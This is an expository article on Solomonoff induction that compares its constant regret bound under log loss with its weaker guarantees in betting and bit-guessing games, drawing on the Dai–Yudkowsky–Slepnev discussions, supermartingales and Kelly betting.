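# Universal prediction under log loss and under bounded payoffs: when Solomonoff induction wins and when it does not

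## Predicting a sequence of bits, and what it means to win

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s by mixing the forecasts of every forecaster that a computer program can express. If players are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to each bit that occurred, no computable rival can beat the mixture by more than a constant. If they instead guess the next bit and win or lose a dollar on each guess, the mixture loses every round on some sequences, while a trivial rival roughly breaks even.

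The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the method in 1964 as a theory of induction, the step from past observations to forecasts of new ones. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made the mathematics rigorous around 1970. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) holds that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018), a doctoral thesis, concludes that the Solomonoff predictor does not qualify as a universal method of prediction. Both accept the theorem about the logarithmic score, but the theorem's value depends partly on which game the predictor has to play.

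### Rounds, losses and regret

Bits arrive one at a time. A strategy is any rule that turns the past bits into a forecast, a bet or a guess. In each round the strategy responds, the next bit appears, and the payoff depends on both the response and that bit. One strategy always gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1. Laplace's rule of succession adapts to the data. After t bits, a of them 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of (a + 1)/(t + 2) of being 1, which is 3/5 after the string 110.

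This setting leaves out much of scientific practice. As Sterkenburg concedes, scientists choose their experiments, receive data in batches and look for general laws as well as forecasts. Rathmanner and Hutter argue, however, that many other inductive problems, including classification and regression, can be rephrased as sequence prediction.

Log loss is a standard measure of how badly a forecast did. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the bit that occurred, and it is measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, zero if the forecast was certain of the right bit, and infinite if it was certain of the wrong one. The log score is the negative of log loss, so higher is better.

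A predictor's total loss is hard to judge on its own, because some sequences are hard for every predictor. If a fair coin generates the bits, even a player who knows this loses 1 bit in every round. A more useful measure is therefore regret, which is a predictor's total loss minus that of the strategy it is compared with. The rule that always forecasts 1/2 loses exactly 1,000 bits over 1,000 rounds, whatever the sequence. A predictor that loses 1,015 bits over those rounds has a regret of 15 bits against that rule, and one that loses 900 bits has a regret of minus 100 bits.

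All losses other than log loss run from 0 to 1. A guess has a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The payoff in dollars is 1 minus twice the loss, so a right guess earns a dollar and a wrong one loses a dollar. A player who gets 400 guesses wrong out of 1,000 has a total loss of 400 and a profit of 200 dollars. Each unit of regret in such a game is worth two dollars.

### What a program can compute, and what it can only approach

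A function is computable if some program returns its value for every input, to any desired accuracy. The rivals in these games are computable strategies. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) justifies this restriction by arguing that any prediction method people could develop is plausibly an algorithm, whereas nature's sequences need not be produced by one. But the restriction might exclude some predictors. Sterkenburg asks whether Paul, the octopus that picked the winners of football matches at the 2010 World Cup by moving to one of two food containers, was a computable prediction method.

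Lower semicomputability is a weaker property that matters just as much. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce approximations that never decrease and that converge to the true value. The program need not indicate how far each approximation is from that value. For example, a number might equal 1/2 if a certain program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. We can approximate this number by running the program and reporting 0 until it halts, then 1/2. The reports converge to the right number in either case, but while they remain at 0, we can't tell from them whether 0 is the final value.

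A measure assigns to each finite string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of the two continuations, x0 and x1, add up to the probability of x. A measure is much the same thing as a forecaster. Dividing the probability of x1 by the probability of x gives the forecast probability that the next bit after x is 1, and multiplying the probabilities a forecaster assigns to each successive bit of a string gives the probability of the whole string.

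In a semimeasure, the probabilities of the two continuations x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x. For example, a program could use coin tosses to print 0 with probability 1/2, print 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise loop forever without printing anything. The probabilities of its two continuations add up to 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that it never prints a bit.

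The theory needs these defective forecasters because no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. A program can, however, list all the machines that read random bits and print output bits, and Levin proved that these machines generate exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that no algorithm determines which programs compute proper probability measures, so the defective ones cannot be filtered out afterwards. The same paper interprets the missing probability either as a real chance that the sequence ends or as a defect of the predictor.

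### The mixture M

The mixture gives each forecaster a weight based on its description length. The description length K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, a machine that can run any program. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the numbers 2⁻ᴷ add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses these weights in its definition. A forecaster with a 20-bit description gets a weight of about 2⁻²⁰, or roughly one in a million, which is also the chance of producing its program with 20 tosses of a fair coin.

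Let ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on be a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with weights w₁, w₂, w₃. Solomonoff's universal mixture is the weighted sum

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

and the Solomonoff predictor forecasts bit b after string x with probability M(xb)/M(x). Since M is a semimeasure, its forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1. Some authors, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, among them, divide both forecasts by their sum to repair this. The repair never lowers either probability, so it never increases log loss.

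An older definition, which doesn't use weights, takes M(x) to be the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input is a sequence of fair coin tosses. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) compares the two definitions. They give the same class of functions, so we lose no generality by using the weighted sum.

A mixture of two forecasters shows how the sum learns. Suppose A always gives a 1 probability 0.9, B always gives it 0.5, and each starts with a weight of 1/2. The mixture's first forecast for a 1 is then 0.7. If a 1 appears, each weight is multiplied by the probability its forecaster gave to that bit. After rescaling, A's weight is about 0.64 and B's is about 0.36, so the next forecast for a 1 is about 0.76. This updating needs no separate rule because it follows from dividing M(xb) by M(x).

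Suppose a forecaster with weight 2⁻²⁰ predicts every bit perfectly, while the rest of the mixture does no better than a fair coin. At first the good forecaster has about a millionth of the total weight and almost no effect on the mixture's predictions. Each round halves the weight of the rest relative to the good forecaster's. After 20 rounds the two weights are about equal, and after 30 the good forecaster has about a thousand times the weight of everything else combined.

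The value of K depends on the choice of universal machine. If a translator from one machine's language to another's takes 100 bits, a forecaster with a 20-bit description on the first machine needs at most 120 bits on the second. The translator adds at most the same constant for every forecaster, but that constant can be large. Sterkenburg proved that the forecasts of two versions of M, built on different machines, need not converge on every sequence. Assigning a forecaster a weight of exactly 2⁻²⁰ therefore requires fixing the machine first.

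### Why no program computes M

A program can approximate M(x) from below by running the first hundred machines on the list for a hundred steps, adding up the weighted output probabilities found so far, then repeating this with a thousand machines and a thousand steps, and so on. But no program can compute M. Sterkenburg gives a short argument for this, which derives from one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

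Suppose a program could compute M. A second program could then build a sequence by computing M's forecast at each step and appending the less probable bit. (If the two probabilities are too close for a finite calculation to rank, it can append either bit whose probability is below 0.51.) The resulting sequence is computable, so some forecaster in the mixture gives each of its bits probability 1 and has no log loss, while M loses at least 0.97 bits in every round. M's regret therefore eventually exceeds the constant bound, however small that forecaster's weight, which is a contradiction. If the weight is 2⁻²⁰, for example, the bound is 20 bits, and M's regret passes it by the 21st round.

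In the contradicting sequence, the next bit is always the one to which M assigns the lower probability. This sequence exists, but it is not computable, and no forecaster in the mixture predicts it with certainty.

The predictor's forecasts are harder to approximate than M itself. A forecast is a ratio of two values of M, and as the approximations to both values rise, the ratio can move either way. The approximations converge, but at no stage does anyone know whether the current figure is too high or too low. This is a main reason for Sterkenburg's negative verdict, because the predictor that matches every computable method is not itself a method that anyone could carry out. The theorems still hold, but M is an ideal predictor, and its results are a standard for real methods to approach.

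### On every sequence, or on average

Regret guarantees come in two kinds. An every-sequence guarantee, such as the constant bound for log loss, bounds the regret on each individual sequence, computable or not. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the rival's complexity as the bound for log loss. For a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰, the bound is 20 bits, because M contains the rival's probabilities multiplied by that weight. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds or on how the bits were chosen.

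An expected guarantee bounds the average regret when a source in the mixture generates the sequence. Solomonoff proved one, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov state a version of it. If a source with a k-bit program generates the bits, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's forecasts and the true probabilities, over infinitely many rounds, is at most about 0.35k plus a constant. For a 20-bit program, the bound is about 7 plus the constant.

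Solomonoff's theorem also bounds M's expected regret against the source itself when the loss is the squared error, because M's expected excess loss on each bit is the square of the gap between its forecast and the true probability. For example, if the true probability of a 1 is 0.7 and M forecasts 0.6, M's squared error is on average 0.1² = 0.01 larger than that of a forecast of 0.7.

A bound that holds on every sequence also holds on average, but the converse is false. If the source produces a 1 with probability 0.9 in every round, a run of 1,000 zeros has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a predictor could get all 1,000 bits of that run wrong and its average loss would barely change. A guarantee on expected loss therefore allows very poor predictions on a particular sequence. The two kinds of guarantee coincide when the source is a single computable sequence, because that sequence has probability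 1 and the average regret is the regret on it.

Sterkenburg calls the corresponding aims reliability and optimality. A reliable method forecasts well whenever the source belongs to an assumed class, here the computable sources, so the claim that a method is reliable is only as credible as the assumption that nature is computable. An optimal method does about as well as any rival in a given pool, whatever the sequence, which requires an assumption about the rivals but not about nature.

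### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in 2009 on the one-logic mailing list. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Wei Dai (2009) saw no reason to assume that the universe is computable and doubted that any probability distribution could be truly universal. For any candidate distribution, we can choose a tiny probability that has a short name and describe an object as the first one to which the distribution gives less than that probability. This description is short, so a universal distribution should have given the object a higher probability.

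Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, answered that Solomonoff's distribution is meant to do as well as any computable distribution someone could place over the universe, and does not assume that the universe is computable. He argued that a person's reasoning about uncomputable things is itself a computation, so the mixture already includes it. Dai at first agreed that a computable human could not win a prediction contest against Solomonoff's distribution. But on 10 June he proposed a contest in which each player guesses one symbol per round. Solomonoff's distribution loses if a computable rival's lead in correct guesses grows without limit.

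Yudkowsky objected the next day that this was the wrong score, because the theorems are about probabilities and the most elegant ones are about accumulated log scores. He trusted a proof that started with correct beliefs and then derived correct decisions, because beliefs are simpler. Dai replied that other theorems concern the number of errors. If Solomonoff's distribution was not guaranteed to be best for decisions, he saw no reason to stop looking for something better.

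In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote under the name cousin_it, turned the dispute into three games between the Solomonoff predictor and a computable human, on sequences that need not be computable:

1. Each player states a probability for the next bit, and the logarithm of the probability of the bit that occurs is added to that player's score.
2. Each player starts with a given sum and in every round may stake part of it on 0 or 1 at even odds, without ever going below zero.
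3. Each player calls 0 or 1 and wins a dollar if the call is right or loses a dollar if it is wrong, with debts allowed.

In the first game, a forecast is itself a move, so M's forecast can be played directly. The second game needs a rule for turning M's forecast into a stake, and the third needs a rule for turning it into a call. The obvious rule for the third is to name whichever bit has the higher probability under M.

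## The log-score game: a constant loss at most

In Slepnev's first game, which uses the log score, no computable player can get more than a constant ahead of M, whatever the sequence and however long the game.

### The proof

Let ν be any forecaster in the mixture, w its weight, and x the string of bits that has appeared so far. M(x) is a sum, and one of its terms is w times ν(x). None of the other terms is negative, so

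M(x) ≥ w ν(x).

Mathematicians call this property dominance. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the inequality with w = 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program for ν. If ν has weight one in a million and gives a string probability one in a thousand, M gives that string probability at least one in a billion.

The next step converts probabilities into losses. Each of M's forecasts is a ratio of two values of M, so if the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the product of the forecasts for those bits is

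M(1)/M(empty) × M(10)/M(1) × M(101)/M(10) = M(101)/M(empty).

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving M(101)/M(empty). Since M(empty) is at most 1, the product is at least M(101). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so M's total log loss on any string x is at most −log₂ M(x). A computable rival ν gives the empty string probability 1, so its total log loss is exactly −log₂ ν(x).

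Subtracting the rival's loss from M's and applying dominance gives

regret ≤ log₂(ν(x)/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w).

This gives the bound of 20 bits for a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰. If the rival gave probability 0 to something that happened, its loss is infinite and the bound holds trivially.

Twenty bits averages out to 0.02 bits per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.00002 over a million. Sterkenburg explains that a constant bound is so strict that M could not lose even 1/t bits more than its rival in every round t, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

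The proof compares the probabilities that M and ν assign to the same string, so *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states the bound without assuming anything about the distribution of the data. The bits may come from a coin, a program, or an opponent who knows M's forecasts and always picks the less likely bit. Even against that opponent, M's total loss exceeds 1 bit per round by at most a constant, so its forecasts must approach 1/2.

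### How large the constant is

Some rivals beat M. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* points out that a machine that prints only 0s has no loss on the sequence of all 0s, while every version of M has some. If the machine's weight is 2⁻²⁰, M loses at most 20 bits in total on that sequence, even over infinitely many rounds.

No other predictor could guarantee a much better bound. Suppose that 2²⁰ rivals each predict a different 20-bit string with certainty. A predictor's probabilities for these strings add up to at most 1, so at least one string gets a probability of 2⁻²⁰ or less. On that string the predictor loses at least 20 bits, and the rival that predicted it loses none.

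Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, illustrates dominance with two forecasters. The first gives a string of n symbols the probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁰⁾, so its loss is n + 10 bits. The second gives the same string the probability 2⁻²ⁿ, so its loss is 2n bits. After one symbol the losses are 11 and 2 bits, after ten symbols they are equal, and after a hundred they are 110 and 200 bits. The first forecaster dominates the second with a constant of 10 bits, but no constant works in the opposite direction.

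The constant may be large for a complicated rival. If the shortest description of a human forecaster took a billion bits, the theorem would allow that person a lead of up to a billion bits over M. Such a lead would take many rounds to build. M's regret against the rule that always assigns probability 1/2 is small, so M loses little more than 1 bit per round on average, and no rival can gain on M much faster than that. Hay concludes that a predictor can do significantly better than M only if M's universal machine needs a long program to describe it.

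The choice of universal machine also changes M's total log loss by at most a constant. Each version of M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears in the mixture of every other version.

### How the weights move

Forecasters A and B from before always give a probability of 0.9 and 0.5, respectively, that the next bit is 1. Suppose A now starts with a weight of 1/4 and B with 3/4, and the bits are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

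| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mixture's forecast for a 1 | Bit | Mixture's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.650 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.481 | 0.708 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.822 | 0.571 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.280 | 0.720 | 0.612 | 1 | 0.71 |

As before, the mixture multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave the observed bit, then rescales the weights. Statisticians call that probability the forecaster's likelihood, and the update is Bayes's rule. A gave probability 0.1 to the 0 in round 3, so its weight drops from 0.519 to 0.178 after rescaling.

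Over the five rounds, the mixture loses 4.65 bits, A loses 3.93 and B loses 5. The mixture's regret is 0.72 bits against A and −0.35 bits against B, within the theorem's respective bounds of 2 and 0.42 bits.

These figures also show why the bound holds. After the fifth bit, A's weight is 0.412, which is 1.65 times its starting weight of 0.25. The base-2 logarithm of 1.65 is 0.72, which is the mixture's regret against A. In general, the mixture falls one bit further behind a forecaster each time that forecaster's weight doubles. A weight cannot exceed 1, so one that starts at 2⁻²⁰ can double at most 20 times, and the mixture can fall at most 20 bits behind that forecaster. The same arithmetic describes an investor who divides money between A and B, so the bound also applies to betting.

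### Why the logarithm

Total log loss depends only on the product of the probabilities given to the bits that occur. Suppose one player gives two successive bits probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, and another gives them 1 and 1/4. Both players give the two-bit string a probability of 1/4, so both lose 2 bits. Their total squared errors differ, at 0.5 for the first player and 0.5625 for the second. Dominance compares the probabilities of whole strings, so it directly bounds total log loss but does not directly bound total squared error.

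The logarithm also makes Bayes's rule the right way to combine forecasters. The probability a forecaster assigns to the whole string is 2 to the power of minus its total log loss in bits. If one forecaster falls 10 bits behind another, its weight relative to the other shrinks by a factor of 1,024. Bayes's rule therefore weights forecasters by their past log loss, which is also how the game scores them.

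Sterkenburg argues that the constant bound justifies Bayes's rule, at least for log loss, even if the weights in M are only shares given to competing predictors and express no beliefs about a source. Philosophers often defend the rule instead as a requirement on rational beliefs, with the weights expressing how strongly someone believes that each source generates the data. Log loss belongs to the mixable games, where a constant bound exists. Other losses need a different updating rule, if they allow such a bound at all.

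Hay goes further and derives the logarithm from three requirements on a measure of accuracy:

- Players should expect their best score from stating their real probabilities, and from nothing else.
- Giving the actual outcome a higher probability should never lower the score.
- The score should change smoothly with the probabilities.

Log loss meets the first requirement: a player who believes that a 1 has probability 0.7 expects to lose 0.88 bits by reporting 0.7 and 1.10 bits by reporting 0.9. If there are at least three possible outcomes, only the logarithm meets all three requirements, apart from a change of scale and an added constant for each outcome. With two outcomes, squared error meets them as well. Hay's argument therefore favours the logarithm for forecasts of whole strings, but it does not rule out squared error for single bits.

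### Two descriptions of M

The proof treats M as a mixture of forecasters. The older, coin-tossing definition instead adds up 2^(−length) over the minimal programs whose output begins with x, that is, ignoring any program that merely adds bits to one already counted. Each program prints one fixed sequence, so it leaves the sum at its first wrong bit. It is not obvious how such programs together could keep up with a rival who forecasts 3/4 in every round.

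Slepnev ran into this difficulty in 2011 while studying an introduction to the subject by the computer scientist Shane Legg. In *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, Slepnev confirmed Yudkowsky's claim about log scores. Slepnev reported that the tricky part was deriving the mixture of fallible forecasters from the programs that never make mistakes, and that the conclusion was trivial after that.

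To illustrate the derivation, suppose a machine T reads its input two bits at a time, printing a 0 if both bits are 0 and a 1 otherwise. With random input, T prints a 1 with probability 3/4. Of the 64 possible six-bit inputs, 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 make it print 110.

Suppose that the universal machine imitates T whenever its program begins with a certain 20-bit code. Nine 26-bit programs then print 110 by way of T. Together they add 9 × 2⁻²⁶ = 2⁻²⁰ × 9/64 to M(110), which is a weight of 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that T gives to 110. We can extend each of the nine programs by two bits in four ways, three of which print a 1 next. Together, the extended programs therefore assign probability 3/4 to the next bit being a 1, although each program's output is deterministic.

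The general proof in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* groups all programs the same way, by the initial code that selects a machine. Each group contributes one machine's output probabilities, multiplied by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of that machine's self-delimiting code.

The mixture must also include every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Levin proved that some machine produces each one, and Hay constructs that machine. An algorithm lists better and better lower bounds on the probability that the semimeasure gives each string. Whenever the bound for a string rises above the share of inputs that currently print it, the algorithm assigns more inputs to that string. It takes them from inputs that have so far printed only a shorter beginning of the string, and Hay proves that enough of these always remain.

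The bound on log loss requires only dominance, which some predictors have without being universal mixtures. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* gives an example, which halves M's probability for every string of two or more bits and assigns probability 1/2 to each of the strings 0 and 1. The new function still dominates every forecaster, and the halving adds at most one bit to the bound. But it is not a universal mixture, because every universal mixture gives some probability to programs that never print a first bit.

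### Rivals with a halting oracle

The bound covers every rival whose forecasts a program can compute, but in 2009 Dai asked what would happen if a person used uncomputable physics to think uncomputable thoughts. Such a person might use a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program eventually halts.

M's regret against a player with this oracle can grow without limit. Let the bits be the binary digits of Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts. The player can use the oracle to work out each digit, so it loses nothing. Omega's digits are random in the strong sense that no lower semicomputable semimeasure gives the first n of them a probability greater than a constant times 2⁻ⁿ. M therefore loses about a bit per round.

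This does not contradict the theorem, since the rival is not in the mixture. The contest is also uneven because only the rival has the oracle. If both players could consult it, we could build a new mixture from all the programs that can query the oracle. One fairly short program in that mixture would use the oracle to compute Omega, and the same proof would apply to the new mixture.

That repair does not produce a predictor that matches every other predictor. M's forecasts are computable with a halting oracle, and Sterkenburg shows that no predictor computable with that oracle is optimal among all such predictors. Putnam's construction of a sequence that defeats a given predictor still works when the predictor and the construction can both use the oracle. It also works with a stronger oracle that answers questions about programs that use the first, and so on at every level.

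### The Busy Beaver sequence

In another of Dai's examples, the rival is a mathematician with no special equipment. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number that any halting program of size n can produce, and it eventually outgrows every computable function of n. Dai's sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. During a long run of ones, a mathematician who recognises the pattern remains sure that another zero will come. Dai argued that M eventually gives too low a probability to another zero ever coming.

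The worry has some basis. In an endless run of 1s, the probability M gives to ever seeing another 0 would fall toward zero, because the forecasters that predict only 1s would come to hold nearly all the weight in the mixture. But players in the log-score game forecast only the next bit, and a player can be certain that a 0 will return while thinking it very unlikely to be next. For example, if the first t bits are all 1s, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(t + 2) that the next bit is 0. This probability shrinks as the run grows, but slowly enough that the rule gives probability 1 to a 0 appearing eventually.

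If the mathematician's probabilities for the next bit are computable, they are in the mixture, and M's regret against them is bounded. A question about the whole future, such as whether a 0 will ever appear, is different because a single 0 would settle it but no finite number of 1s could.

Yudkowsky had doubted that Dai's question made a fair game, and Dai later turned the sequence into a series of bets. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰ dollars whatever the bit is, and a bet on 0 pays a dollar if the bit is 0. Dai argued that the 0s are so rare and so hard to locate that a person does best by always betting on 1. A player who trusts M bets on 0 whenever M gives it a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. According to Dai, M keeps doing so in rounds whose numbers have a short description in terms of the runs already seen, such as round 2 × BB(2ⁿ). In each of these rounds the bit is 1 and the player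 forgoes 2⁻¹⁰⁰ dollars, so over infinitely many of them the total shortfall grows without limit.

The same forecasts incur almost no loss in the log-score game. If M assigns probability 2⁻⁹⁰ to a 0 and a 1 appears, the loss is about 1.4 × 2⁻⁹⁰ bits. Dai's example is therefore a good objection to betting on M's probabilities under these payoffs, but it does not contradict the bound on log loss.

### Beliefs in uncomputable notation

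Dai accepted Yudkowsky's argument about log scores provided that players may not write their beliefs in uncomputable notation. A player using such notation might believe that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and be able to win BB(101) by guessing 0 correctly. This player may be able to see that the bet is worth taking without calculating either number. Dai saw no reason to forbid such beliefs, and argued that if we allow them, M is no longer guaranteed to be the best predictor.

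A rival who gives 0 a probability of 1/BB(100) in every round is computable and already in the mixture. BB(100) is a single whole number, so some program prints it, even if nobody can tell which program does.

A rival who gives 0 a probability of 1/BB(t) in each round t is not computable, so the theorem does not apply. Yet this rival gains little in log score over a computable player who gives 0 a probability of 2⁻ᵗ. If only 1s appear, the computable player loses less than 2 bits in total. If a 0 appears late in the game, the rival loses far more, because 1/BB(t) is then far smaller than 2⁻ᵗ. The uncomputable number matters in Dai's example because the prize is also enormous.

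We could include such beliefs by mixing all the forecasters that a given notation can define, and the proof would again bound the mixture's regret against each of them. But no definable distribution P dominates every other, as Dai had already shown by adapting Berry's paradox. For each n, there is a first object to which P gives a probability below some threshold that shrinks far faster than 1/3ⁿ. A new distribution can give this object probability 1/3ⁿ. The ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit as n increases, so no fixed weight w can satisfy the dominance inequality. This construction works for every definable P, though defining the new distribution may require a richer language than the one that defined P.

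Dai later asked, in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, whether Solomonoff induction might still be good enough in practice, meaning that an AI that approximated it would do as well as any other agent we might build. By the theorem, M itself meets this standard when the agents are computable and the score is total log loss. The theorem does not extend to approximations of M. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that the halting problem rules out any good computable approximation to the full mixture.

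## Betting a share of one's capital

In Slepnev's second game, the players bet at even odds, winning or losing the amount they stake, and can't go into debt. Suppose each starts with a dollar.

Without the ban on debt, a gambler could profit without limit on any sequence with infinitely many 1s by always betting on 1 and doubling the stake after every loss. *Integer Valued Betting strategies and Turing Degrees* (2015) describes this doubling system, which was popular in eighteenth-century France. If the first stake is a dollar, nine losses in a row cost 511 dollars, but winning the tenth bet, of 512 dollars, recovers the losses and leaves a profit of one dollar. With unlimited credit, the gambler therefore gains a dollar each time a 1 appears. Without credit, a long enough run of 0s leaves the gambler unable to cover the next stake.

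### Turning a forecast into a stake

A player with a forecast can split all of their capital between bets on 0 and 1 in proportion to the forecast probabilities. For example, a player who has $1 and gives 1 a probability of 0.7 bets 70 cents on 1 and 30 cents on 0. The bet on the correct bit doubles and the other is lost, so the player has $1.40 after a 1 and $0.60 after a 0. Betting 40 cents on 1 and keeping the other 60 cents would have the same result.

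Each round therefore multiplies the capital by twice the probability given to the bit that occurred. After a string x of n bits, a player who started with a dollar has

capital = 2ⁿ × (probability given to x).

The base-2 logarithm of the capital is n minus the player's total log loss. A player who has lost 4 bits over 10 rounds has 2⁶ = 64 dollars. A difference in log loss becomes a ratio of capitals, and the dominance inequality M(x) ≥ w ν(x) becomes

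M's capital ≥ w × the rival's capital.

This holds on every sequence and at every moment. It also covers rivals who don't use probabilities, because every stake implies a forecast. A player who stakes a share s of their capital on 1 bets as if the probability of a 1 were (1 + s)/2.

Suppose an investor gives 25 cents to forecaster A and 75 cents to forecaster B from the log-score game. A again assigns probability 0.9 to a 1, B assigns 0.5, and the bits are again 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. A multiplies its money by 1.8 for each 1 and by 0.2 for the 0, which turns 25 cents into about 52. B makes no net bets and still has 75 cents. The investor's total of $1.27 is 2⁵ times the probability the mixture gave the string. A now has 41% of the money, which is also its weight in the mixture after the fifth bit.

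On the contradicting sequence, M always bets at least as much on the wrong bit as on the right one, so its capital never rises above the first dollar. A rival of weight 2⁻²⁰ can then never have more than about a million dollars. M also never goes broke. The rule that makes no net bets always keeps its dollar, so if it has weight 2⁻¹⁰, M always has at least about a tenth of a cent. M can lose forever and stay above this floor only because it stakes quickly shrinking shares of its capital, which add up to less than 7 over infinitely many rounds.

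### The largest supermartingale

Mathematicians describe a bettor by a function m that gives the capital after each string. At even odds, the present capital is the average of the two amounts the bettor might have after the next bit:

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1))/2.

A nonnegative function that satisfies this equation is a martingale. The study of betting strategies in probability theory began with Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis, according to *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (2021).

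In a supermartingale, m(x) may be larger than the average. *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales* (Muchnik, 2008) interprets this as a bettor who may throw away some money before each round. Betting with M requires this option because M's forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, and the bettor then places the remaining share of the capital on neither bit.

If a supermartingale m starts with a dollar or less, dividing m(x) by 2ⁿ gives a semimeasure, and multiplying a semimeasure by 2ⁿ gives such a supermartingale. The lower semicomputable supermartingales therefore include one that is largest up to a constant factor, namely 2ⁿM(x). Muchnik calls a sequence nonrandom if this supermartingale grows without limit on it. His definition agrees with the standard one, which Per Martin-Löf gave in terms of statistical tests. No computable bettor can get arbitrarily rich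 on a sequence that is random in this sense.

There is no largest computable martingale, for the same reason that no program computes M. For any candidate, some program generates a sequence on which the candidate's capital stays bounded, while a rival who runs that program doubles their money in every round.

Claus-Peter Schnorr objected to Martin-Löf's definition because of this gap. *Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces* (2012) explains that the martingales behind the definition are only lower semicomputable, so a program could not carry them out as betting strategies. M's stakes are as hard to approximate as its forecasts. Slepnev later asked, in *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now*, whether there is also a largest supermartingale among those that may gain at most a dollar per round.

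### A constant factor as a delay

Whether a factor of 2⁻²⁰ is a serious handicap depends on how fast capital grows. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an informed bettor divides the capital 60 to 40 in every round. Heads multiplies the capital by 1.2 and tails by 0.8, so on average its logarithm grows by

0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.029 bits per round.

John Kelly proved in 1956 that no other strategy has a higher long-run growth rate. The ERCIM News article *Optimal Gambling Strategies When Testing by Betting* gives Kelly's general formula, in which the best rate is the relative entropy between the biased coin and a fair one. Relative entropy is the average log loss that a player saves by knowing the true probabilities.

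At 0.029 bits per round, capital doubles about every 34 rounds. A bettor who starts 20 bits behind, with only a ten-thousandth of a cent, all of it in this strategy, needs 20 doublings to get back to one dollar. That takes about 690 rounds, by which time the informed bettor, who started with a dollar, typically has a million. Luck has a large effect over that many rounds, since the standard deviation of the logarithm of capital is about 7.5 bits. M would recover sooner than the bound implies, because the mixture also contains simpler strategies that do well on this coin, such as betting by Laplace's rule.

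The informed bettor in this example does not maximise expected capital. Staking everything on heads in every round gives an expected capital of $38 after 20 rounds, compared with $2.19 for the 60–40 division, but the all-in bettor has only about one chance in 27,000 of having any money left. Breiman warns in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* that betting everything on a favourable coin leads to almost certain bankruptcy, and that a bettor can avoid this by staking a small fixed fraction.

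### Drawing one strategy and keeping it

Slepnev also found an argument that requires neither forecasts nor even odds. It applies to any game in which a player's total winnings can never be negative. Before the first round, the player draws one computable strategy at random, with probability equal to its weight, and follows it forever. If the strategies have winnings W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on at some moment, the player's expected winnings are

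w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + w₃W₃ + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least w times the winnings of any strategy with weight w, as in the dominance proof. Slepnev thought the resulting player looked rather stupid because it never learns anything, but on average over the draw it has the same guarantee as M in the second game.

That average may depend on a very improbable draw. Suppose a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰ has turned its dollar into 2³⁰ dollars. The player's expected capital is then at least 1,024 dollars, yet the player follows this rival in only about one draw in a million. In all the other draws, the player might have a dollar or nothing.

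The guarantee is also weak if winnings grow linearly. When a rival's capital grows exponentially, a player with a millionth of it is behind by a fixed number of rounds, like the 690 in the coin example. But if the rival earns a dollar per round and the player is guaranteed only a millionth of that, the delay can keep growing. The player may need a million rounds to earn what the rival earned in one, and a billion to earn what the rival earned in a thousand.

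Lending the players money so that their totals stay positive does not help either. In 1,000 rounds of the dollar-a-guess game, a loan of 1,000 dollars prevents debt. A perfect rival then finishes with 2,000 dollars, and a player who gives that rival a weight of one in a million is guaranteed an expected total of only a fifth of a cent. After repaying the loan, that player could be down almost 1,000 dollars, and 1,000 dollars is the most anyone can lose in this game.

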